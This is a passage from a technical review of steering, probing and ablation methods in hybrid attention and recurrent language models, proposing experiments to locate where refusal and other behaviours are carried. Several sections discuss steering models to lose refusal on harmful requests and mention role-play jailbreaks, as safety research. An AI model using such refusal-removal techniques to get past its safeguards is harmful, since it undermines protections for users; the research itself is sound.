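When the model later reads the matrix with a query $q$, the atom contributes $a_i (r_i \cdot q)\, p_i$, so $r_i$ determines which queries retrieve the atom and $p_i$ determines what the read returns.

The rest of the model then ran as usual, and Young measured how far its next-token probabilities moved from the originals. In the hybrid, the atom shifted these probabilities less than deleting the write did at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions, taken from one head in each of three layers. A random atom with the same activation usually shifted them more than deletion did. The table gives the results for all five models.

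| Model | Has attention layers | Atom did less damage than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Yes | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 48% |
| Mamba-2-370M | No | 88.1% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | No | 45.3% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | No | 48.3% |

The Mamba-2 result shows that the method can work in a model with no attention. But the method performed at about chance on three of the five models, including the larger model from the same hybrid family, so having attention doesn't explain where it works. An appendix reports a success rate above 89 percent throughout the Qwen range, which contradicts the 4B result. Young suggests that the autoencoder for the 4B model learned to rebuild the whole state well without matching individual writes. DeltaNet's state never decays, so it accumulates the entire history and no longer resembles the latest write.

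Doing less damage than deletion is also a weak test. In the small hybrid, the typical atom still changed the model's most likely next token at about 40 percent of its positions, compared with 63 to 70 percent for deletion. When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, fewer than 1 percent of the atoms reappeared.

Young then used the method to steer. The change in a token's logit should be roughly

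$$\Delta \ell \approx G\,(r_i \cdot q_t)(p_i \cdot u)$$

where $u$ is the token's output vector and $G$ reflects how much of the write has survived. The paper reports that this formula explains 98 percent of the variation in measured effects with no fitted parameters, but its appendix describes fitting $G$ separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token. When Young used the formula to choose new writes, it predicted the direction of the change in 84.6 percent of 2,000 trials but was a poor guide to its size, with a correlation of 0.16.

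In the small hybrid, strong writes at three consecutive tokens made words that the model had first ranked between 100th and 1,000th appear in every continuation, up from a third without the edit. Less likely words never appeared. The same kind of edit had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2. In Qwen3.5-4B, amplifying features that were active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per text, while amplifying random features did not reduce them. A similar attempt to change the use of capitalised words failed.

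Paulo and colleagues had steered recurrent states two years before this work, which Young describes as apparently the first steering of a recurrent cache. Its new element is control over single writes. In the hybrid, the edit begins in a recurrent state, but the later attention layers still run and may carry its effect to the answer. Young tries to trace which heads read three of the atoms from layer 9, but one of the heads named is in layer 5, which runs before layer 9 and can't have read anything written there.

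### Removing channels instead of attention heads

In transformers, researchers find the parts that copy earlier text by switching off attention heads. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, built a counterpart for state-space models, which have no such heads. Their prompts repeat one token several times among random tokens and end with that token. A model that copies gives extra probability to the tokens that followed it earlier. For each channel $c$, meaning one number in the vector that a state-space block adds to the residual stream, they computed

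$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left| u_c \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial u_c} \right|\,\right]$$

Here $u_c$ is the channel's value and $p(y)$ is the probability of the token to be copied. The score estimates how strongly the channel affects copying. The researchers set the highest-scoring channels to zero and compared the drop in copying with the drop from zeroing the same number of random channels. A negative figure means copying became stronger.

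| Model | Channels removed | Loss, high-scoring channels | Loss, random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1% | 68% | −92% |
| Mamba-130M | 5% | 98% | 6% |
| Mamba-130M | 10% | 94% | 58% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11% | 36% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 10% | 90% | 39% |

At 5 percent the difference is large in both models, so copying without attention depends on a small share of the channels. At 1 percent the results are erratic. In Falcon-Mamba the random channels mattered more, and in Mamba-130M removing random channels nearly doubled the copying signal. A second test, which required picking the right one of five similar passages, gave a smaller difference in Mamba-130M, with losses of 64 and 27 percent at 5 percent of channels. Bajaj and colleagues also tested RecurrentGemma and list it with the state-space models, but it uses local attention, so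 it is a hybrid.

The channels may not be specific to copying. The score is high for any channel that strongly affects the answer, including channels the model needs for all its predictions. Testing the model on ordinary text with these channels removed would show whether the damage is mainly to copying. Zeroing a channel also removes everything the block writes there, whether or not it came from the recurrent state, so the experiment shows that copying depends on the blocks' output but not that it depends on their recurrent state.

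Attribution tools could help to separate these sources. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, rewrote the recurrence so that each earlier token $j$ has an explicit weight in the output at token $t$:

$$\alpha_{tj} = C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$$

The weights resemble attention weights, but they needn't be positive or add up to one, and the layer still keeps only a fixed-size state. Mamba has a separate set for every channel, far too many to inspect by hand. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, combined these sets into one score per pair of tokens that also accounts for the convolution, the gate and the output map. On a copying task with known sources, their best result for Mamba-2 was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for the weights of Ali and colleagues. The method is approximate unless the researcher removes one nonlinear step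 from the model and retrains it.

### Why results on pure Mamba may not carry over to a hybrid

A state-space layer trained alongside attention may learn a different function from one trained without it. In a purely recurrent model, the recurrent layers must also handle nearby words precisely. Cabannes and colleagues argue that this occupies most of those layers and leaves few for long-range memory. In a hybrid with sliding-window attention, the attention layers can handle the nearby words. Their hybrids, with only half the layers recurrent, found items in long texts more reliably than a purely recurrent model of the same size. They did not directly measure what each layer does, but halving the number of recurrent layers should not have improved long-range memory if those layers had the same function in both models.

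Retrieval is a second example. Pure state-space models do the aggregating in their own heads, while in Zamba2 the attention layers do it. Bick and colleagues found that replacing one retrieval head in a trained state-space model with an attention head raised the model's MMLU score more than putting the attention head anywhere else. A method that finds or edits aggregating heads could therefore work in a pure model but have nothing to act on in a hybrid's recurrent layers.

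The division of labour between attention and the recurrent state can also shift after the main training. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B long documents followed by questions. In one condition, information from the document could reach the question only through attention, and in another only through the recurrent state. All layers worked normally within the document and within the question. They then fine-tuned the model and repeated the tests, and did the same with Quest, a text-based game.

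| Task | Model | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Before fine-tuning | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Questions | After fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Quest | Before fine-tuning | 27.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Quest | After fine-tuning | 78.5% | 52.0% | 4.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the attention route and left the recurrent one almost unchanged. The recurrent layers still contribute despite the low scores, since the model does much better with both routes than with attention alone. Training can also increase their contribution. When Lee and colleagues added a training pass in which attention could not reach the earlier text, the model used its recurrent state more, and accuracy on questions rose by a further 3.9 points on average. So what a hybrid's recurrent layers carry depends on how developers train it, even when the architecture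 stays the same. Safety training is also fine-tuning, so it could move refusal towards attention in a hybrid, whereas in pure Mamba refusal must stay in the recurrent layers. No experiment has tested this.

Success on pure Mamba shows that a method can work without attention, but not that it works through the Mamba layers of a given hybrid. For example, Bosco and Srinivasan's combined treatment for role-play jailbreaks worked on Falcon-Mamba but backfired at the Mamba outputs of Zamba2. Success on a hybrid also doesn't show that a method will work without attention. Young's edits steered text in a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and did nothing in Mamba-2, although those two models also differ in size, training data and type of recurrence. Most comparisons between hybrids and attention-free models are confounded by such differences. Paulo and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison by matching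 Mamba and BTLM for size and training text, but BTLM is a transformer, not a hybrid.

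## Which experiments would show what a success says about the non-attention layers?

A method applied at one layer can take effect through other layers, so a decisive experiment has to control which layers can respond. The easiest design steers the output of only one kind of layer, but it rules out the fewest explanations. Stronger designs stop one kind of layer from responding, compare models with different proportions of attention layers, or move the recurrent state from one run to another.

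### Steering at one kind of output

A researcher could steer Qwen3.5-9B at its eight attention outputs and, in a separate test, at the outputs of the eight Gated DeltaNet layers directly below them. The two tests would use the same number of sites at almost the same depths, unlike Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison of sites in Zamba2.

The pushes also need to be the same size. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which steers models towards higher or lower confidence, sets its baseline push at 3 percent of the average length of the residual-stream vector at each layer. If each push were scaled to the component's own output instead, pushes to components with small outputs would barely change the stream. The best strength can differ between sites, so testing several strengths is more informative than testing one.

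Even a well-matched comparison cannot rule out any of the five readings. In Qwen3.5, as at Zamba2's Mamba outputs, the push acts on the residual stream, so every later layer can respond to it. If the researcher uses the same direction in both tests, the two tests do almost the same thing. If each site has its own direction, a difference in results shows which direction works better but not which layers produce the effect.

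This design can be more informative if the push is made after the last attention layer, where no attention layer can respond to it except through the words the model goes on to write. Success there would rule out, for a push at that depth, both that the method works only through attention and that it needs both kinds of layer. Qwen3.5 can't be used for this test because it ends with an attention layer. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, trained small Gated DeltaNet models with a single attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. In the early and middle versions, a long stretch of linear-attention layers follows it. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because a late push has few layers left to act through.

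A probe changes nothing in the model, so its counterpart is arithmetic. If a linear probe with weights $w$ reads the residual stream $x$ directly, its score is a sum:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot e + \sum_{\text{attention}} w\cdot m_l + \sum_{\text{non-attention}} w\cdot m_l + \sum_{\text{feed-forward}} w\cdot f_l$$

Here $e$ is the token's embedding, $m_l$ is a mixer's output and $f_l$ is a feed-forward output. Comparing each term on harmful and harmless prompts shows which components write the signal that the probe reads. It doesn't show where the signal began, since a DeltaNet layer may only pass on information from an attention layer. To test that, a researcher can replace the attention outputs on harmful prompts with those from matched harmless prompts and check whether the probe still detects harm.

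### Holding one kind of layer at its unsteered output

Path-specific mediation adds the steering vector as usual but prevents one kind of layer from responding to it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model without steering and record the output of every token mixer at every position.
2. Run it on the same text with steering, and overwrite the outputs of the held layers with the recorded ones.
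3. Take the next token from the steered run, append it to the text in both runs, and repeat.

The held layers still contribute their usual output, so the model should still recognise a harmful request. However, these layers can't pass on the change that steering makes.

Let $R_0$ be the refusal rate without steering, and $R(S)$ the rate with steering when only the mixers in the set $S$ can respond. The quantity to estimate is

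$$v(S) = R_0 - R(S)$$

for both kinds of layer ($AN$), attention only ($A$), non-attention only ($N$) and neither ($\varnothing$). These are the four cells of the earlier two-switch table, except that "off" now means "unable to respond". The last cell, $v(\varnothing)$, is the part of the effect that passes only through the residual stream and the feed-forward parts.

Holding layers at their unsteered outputs takes five measurements instead of the eight needed when switching layers off. Holding them changes nothing when there is no steering, so all four cells share one unsteered baseline. When layers are switched off, each altered model needs its own baseline.

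The numbers in this example are invented:

| Mixers that can respond | Refusal rate | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90% | – |
| Both kinds | 30% | 60 points |
| Attention only | 70% | 20 points |
| Non-attention only | 60% | 30 points |
| Neither | 80% | 10 points |

The interaction is $60 - 20 - 30 + 10 = 20$ points. The total effect therefore splits into four parts:

- 10 points pass through neither mixer.
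- Attention adds 10 points without help from the other layers (20 − 10).
- The non-attention layers add 20 points without help from attention (30 − 10).
- The remaining 20 points appear only when both kinds can respond.

Attention contributes only 10 points by itself, but a researcher who held only attention fixed would see the effect fall from 60 to 30 points and might credit attention with half of it. No single one of the five readings fits these results. They support the conclusion that the non-attention layers carry some of the effect without attention, and that a third of the effect needs both.

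The shared 20 points would come at least partly from chains, in which one kind of layer responds to a change that the other has written to the stream. To find which kind responds to the other, the researcher can remove the non-attention layers' response from the attention layers' input while leaving it in the stream for everything else.

Statisticians describe these quantities as direct and indirect effects. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) calculates them for one layer from patched runs:

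$$\text{Total} = P(x') - P(x)$$
$$\text{Direct} = P(x',\, a \leftarrow a(x)) - P(x)$$
$$\text{Indirect} = P(x,\, a \leftarrow a(x')) - P(x)$$

$P$ is the probability of the output, $x$ and $x'$ are the original and altered inputs, and $a$ is the layer's activation. For steering, $x$ is the unsteered run and $x'$ is the steered one. With attention as the layer of interest, the direct effect in the example is the 30 points that remain when attention can't respond. Measuring the indirect effect requires another unsteered run, with attention's steered outputs copied into it. The two effects need not add up to the total, so reporting only one hides any interaction.

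### The closest precedent, in transformers

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used a similar design to study refusal steering in the transformers Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered the models to answer 100 harmful requests and to refuse 100 harmless ones. At each token they ran the model without steering, stored the activations they wanted to freeze, and inserted them into the steered run. In two further tests they only subtracted the steering vector from a component's input, which removes the vector's direct effect on that component but not the changes that reach it through other components.

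| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in where attention looks (its weights) | 8.8 points |
| All changes in what attention copies (its values) | 64.0 points |
| Only the vector's direct effect on those values | 47.0 points |
| Only the vector's direct effect on feed-forward parts | 45.2 points |

Steering worked mostly by changing what attention copied and hardly at all by changing which positions it copied from. The losses from blocking the weights, the values and the feed-forward inputs add up to 118 points because the routes overlap, so they can't be read as shares of the effect. For example, a change can pass through a feed-forward part and then through an attention value, and blocking either one stops it.

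A researcher could divide a hybrid's recurrent layer in a similar way. For Gated DeltaNet, the parts are the value each token writes, the key and decay that control how it is stored, and the query that reads it. If steering works as it does in these transformers, changes to the written values should matter most. Apparently no one has published a test of this, or of path-specific mediation for any alignment method on a hybrid.

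### Three ways for the effect to leak

Steering can also affect the held layers through the text the model generates. If steering makes an answer begin with "Sure", the next unsteered pass also receives that word as input, which changes the held layers' outputs. Refusal rates measured over whole answers therefore combine steering's effect inside the network with its effect through the text. Researchers can remove the text effect by feeding both runs the same fixed answer and comparing their predictions at each token. Cheng and colleagues did this in their analysis of individual connections, counting only positions where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens.

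Steering can also leak through recurrent states. If a researcher overwrites a DeltaNet layer's output only at the last token of the prompt, the layer's state will already contain information from steered inputs at earlier tokens, and this will affect its output once the answer begins. The researcher must therefore overwrite the output at every position. The unsteered run also needs its own recurrent states and KV cache from the start, or the steering will contaminate the baseline.

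Some layouts make the separation impossible. In Zamba2, attention reaches the stream only through Mamba outputs, so holding all the later Mamba outputs fixed would also block attention. The "attention only" and "neither" conditions would then give the same result by construction. A partial solution is to let each Mamba layer respond to the attention output but not to the steered stream. Interleaved models such as Qwen3.5 and Jamba don't have this problem. In Falcon-H1, the researcher can hold one of the two parallel outputs fixed before the model adds them.

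Zamba2 poses a further difficulty for methods that edit weights, because researchers can't match an edit to its shared attention weights with an edit to a single Mamba layer.

### Comparing models with different shares of attention

Mediation shows which layers carry a method's effect in one model. To learn whether the method would work with less attention, a researcher needs models that differ in their share of attention and in little else. A public set of such models already exists from *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. Su and colleagues studied 52 of its checkpoints, which cover five kinds of linear attention. Besides DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, these are:

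- HGRN, which keeps its state as a single vector instead of a matrix
- RetNet, which fades old information at a fixed rate
- GLA, which adjusts the rate to the input

Each kind comes in two sizes, 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and five layouts. The set also includes one all-attention transformer at each size. All the models have 24 layers.

| Layout | Attention layers | Linear-attention layers |
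|---|---|---|
| All linear | 0 | 24 |
| 24:1 | 1 | 23 |
| 12:1 | 2 | 22 |
| 6:1 | 4 | 20 |
| 3:1 | 8 | 16 |
| All attention | 24 | 0 |

The labels give the ratio of total layers to attention layers, so a third of the layers in the 3:1 models are attention, compared with a quarter in Qwen3.5. All models of the same size were trained on the same web text with the same settings, the smaller ones for 20 billion tokens and the larger ones for 100 billion.

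A researcher could apply the same probe or steering procedure to each model and plot the method's success against the share of attention layers. If the method worked equally well in every model, from all-linear to all-attention, that would show that neither kind of layer is indispensable in this set, though the method could still work through different mechanisms in different models. A steady rise in success with more attention layers would suggest that attention helps. If the method failed in the all-linear model but worked fully in every model with at least one attention layer, it would need some attention, but very little.

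Some of the suite's ordinary test scores stay flat as attention is added, and others rise. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, average scores on general language tests mostly stay between 0.55 and 0.57 whatever the layout. Scores on a set of long-text recall tests start between about 0.1 and 0.35 without attention, and at 3:1 most families approach or exceed the transformer's score of about 0.42. A probe for a fact stated earlier in the text would therefore probably do better with more attention simply because more of the models can recall the fact. A fair comparison would use only prompts that every model handles correctly. Results from one kind of linear attention also can't be assumed to hold for the others, since the paper reports near-zero recall for RetNet even with attention layers added.

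These are base models, so testing refusal would require giving all of them the same safety training. That could itself change the result, because fine-tuning can make a model rely more on attention. Probes for sentiment or truthfulness would avoid this problem. The models are also small, and those with 340 million parameters have almost no recall ability. No published study appears to have run an alignment method across the suite.

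Bae and colleagues trained a second series of models, each with one billion parameters and the same amount of training computation. The ratios of transformer to Mamba blocks were 1:0, 1:1, 1:3, 1:5, 1:12 and 0:1. Because transformer blocks need more computation per text, the models with more Mamba blocks presumably saw more text, which could slightly improve their results relative to the others.

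### Transplanting what steering leaves behind

A transplant experiment can test whether the recurrent state carries a method's effect. The researcher steers the model only while it reads a harmful request. Just before the answer begins, the researcher copies either the recurrent states or the KV cache from that run into an unsteered run on the same prompt.

If copying the states alone reproduces the loss of refusal, the non-attention layers have carried the effect from the prompt to the answer. This rules out the attention-only and neither-mixer explanations for this stage. If copying the cache alone also reproduces it, either memory is enough. If neither works alone but copying both does, the effect needs both. If copying both does nothing, the method probably works by steering the model while it writes the answer. Attention layers still run during the answer and may help the model use the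 copied states, so the strictest version of the experiment also fixes their outputs at their unsteered values.

Existing experiments have each used part of this design. Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent states from another, but they did so to study instructions and recall. Paulo and colleagues changed behaviour by steering recurrent states, but in models without attention.

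Copying activations at one layer is not enough. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in two transformers on tasks such as English-to-Spanish translation. They gave each model ten examples, with inputs and outputs either correctly paired or shuffled. They then copied the final token's activation from the correct run into the shuffled run at a chosen layer and every later layer. Copying it only at the chosen layer produced less than 2 percent of the effect of copying it at all of those layers.

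A steering vector at that same layer produced 54 percent of the reference effect in the Qwen model and 82 percent in the Llama model. But these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference between the two runs, and vectors of natural length had little effect. Steering can therefore succeed without recreating the activation the model normally uses. In a hybrid, a very long vector might work through non-attention layers that play no part in ordinary refusal.

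The study also shows that random directions alone are not a sufficient control. The Llama model responded specifically to the steering vector for its task, but the Qwen model also responded to other structured directions of the same length. Controls should therefore include vectors from unrelated tasks.

Shih and colleagues also ran a stricter test of what an edit does. They trained a transformer to track a changing state through a series of moves, then altered its internal record of the current state. The model's next prediction matched the result of applying the upcoming move to the altered state in 80 percent of cases on one version of the task and 91 percent on another, compared with about 2 percent for control edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the move, the prediction changed with it. A comparable test for refusal would copy the recurrent state from a harmful prompt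 into a harmless one and then vary the follow-up question. If the state encodes a judgement about harm, the model should refuse to help and also answer yes when asked whether the request is harmful. If the state only makes refusal phrases more likely, the model should refuse to help but not answer yes to that question.

Researchers can also move blocks between models, as in the swap between Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. To study refusal, they could put a chat model's non-attention mixers into the base model it was trained from. The two models should have similar internal coordinates, so the swap may need no translation. If refusal appeared, safety training must have changed something important in those layers. If it didn't, the change might be elsewhere or depend on several parts at once.

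### What to put in place of a removed output

The choice of replacement determines what an ablation measures:

- **Zero** also removes any constant part of the output, as in the Falcon-H1 ablations.
- **The mean** over many texts keeps that part, but it may be a vector that no real text produces.
- **A resampled output**, taken from a different prompt, has a realistic size but carries the wrong information, which may mislead the model.
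- **The unsteered output** for the same text removes only the response to the method. It can't show whether the model needs the component for the task.

Replacing layer outputs with zeros, means or resampled values can damage the model's competence. Using outputs from an unsteered run is less disruptive, but it still combines activations that never occur together in normal use, so the researcher needs to check competence in that case too.

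### Very large activations around attention layers

Ranking components by activation size is especially misleading in hybrids. In August 2026, Su and colleagues reported that a few entries in the residual stream grow far larger than the rest, mostly at the first token, punctuation and common short words. These spikes peak just before attention layers. In the 12:1 models, the peak was in the layer directly before attention in at least 99.4 percent of cases for all five kinds of linear attention. As the share of attention rises, the spikes join into plateaus. The same pattern appeared in 12 other public checkpoints from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families.

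In one Gated DeltaNet model, layer 11, a linear-attention layer, wrote a spike into the residual stream. Attention layer 12 then attended heavily to that token and wrote an opposite value that mostly cancelled the spike. When the researchers trained models with the attention layer at a different depth, the spike moved with it. The spike is large because of how the two kinds of layer work together, so although a ranking by size would credit layer 11, the size is not evidence that the linear-attention layer acts independently.

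Spikes can also distort a steering comparison. If the researcher sets each push as a fraction of the average activation length, and that average includes the spiking tokens, pushes just before attention layers will be larger than elsewhere. Using the median length or leaving those tokens out would reduce the problem.

The spikes matter to the model. Su and colleagues set the four largest entries of the first token to zero at the input of every attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks in six Gated DeltaNet models fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. In two of the models, they compared different replacements on four retrieval tests:

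| Change at every attention input | 340M model | 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four largest entries set to zero | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Four largest entries set to their mean over the prompt | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Four random entries set to zero | 29.3% | 47.1% |

Zeroing the spikes did far more damage than replacing them with the mean in the smaller model, but less damage in the larger one. If a study used only one replacement, its choice could therefore change which model appears to depend more on its spikes.

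Rescaling causes part of the damage. Before each mixer, the model divides the stream by its overall size, so deleting the largest entries makes all the others bigger. When the researchers kept the original divisor, accuracy was 15.2 percent in the smaller model and 22.3 percent in the larger, so rescaling doesn't explain all of the loss.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because the random entries were much smaller than the spikes. A control for these activations can match the number of entries but not their size. Su and colleagues searched 4,096 attention inputs in each model for four other entries of similar combined size and found none. The largest alternatives were typically 7 percent of the spikes' size in one model and 17 percent in the other.

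### From results to conclusions

Bosco and Srinivasan's Zamba2 experiments steer at one kind of output, which is the weakest of these designs and appears to be the only one published for an alignment method on a hybrid. Mediation analysis of refusal steering has been done on transformers. Nobody appears to have tried the attention-ratio sweep or the transplant of steered states for refusal or any other safety behaviour in a hybrid.

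The table assumes that the altered models remain competent and that the controls show little effect.

| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The method works on the intact hybrid | It works on this model. All five readings remain possible. |
| It works at non-attention outputs | These are effective places to steer. Later layers of either kind may carry the effect. |
| Full effect with attention held, none with non-attention layers held | The non-attention layers carry the effect. |
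| Full effect with non-attention layers held, none with attention held | Attention carries the effect. The success says nothing about whether non-attention layers could. |
| Full effect with either kind held, none with both held | Either kind is enough. |
| No effect when either kind is held | The method needs both kinds in this model. |
| Full effect with both kinds held | The residual stream and feed-forward parts are enough. |
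| Partial effects in several conditions | The route is mixed, and the four cells show how the effect divides. |
| Equal success at every share of attention, including none | Models trained this way don't need attention for the method. Their routes may differ. |
| Success rises with the share of attention | Attention helps the method, or the models are better at the task. |
| Steered recurrent states alone reproduce the effect | The recurrent state can carry the effect from prompt to answer. |

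A claim that a method transfers to a hybrid should report at least the following:

- the number, order and type of the layers, any shared weights, and any attention window compared with the length of the prompts
- where the researcher estimated the direction, where and at which tokens they applied it, and the length of the push compared with natural differences between prompts
- results over several strengths, with random directions and directions from unrelated tasks as controls
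- the effect with attention held, with non-attention layers held, and with both held
- the replacement value in every ablation, and a control that changes equally many layers at similar depths
- coherence, refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones in every condition
- the number of prompts and the uncertainty of each result, including the interaction
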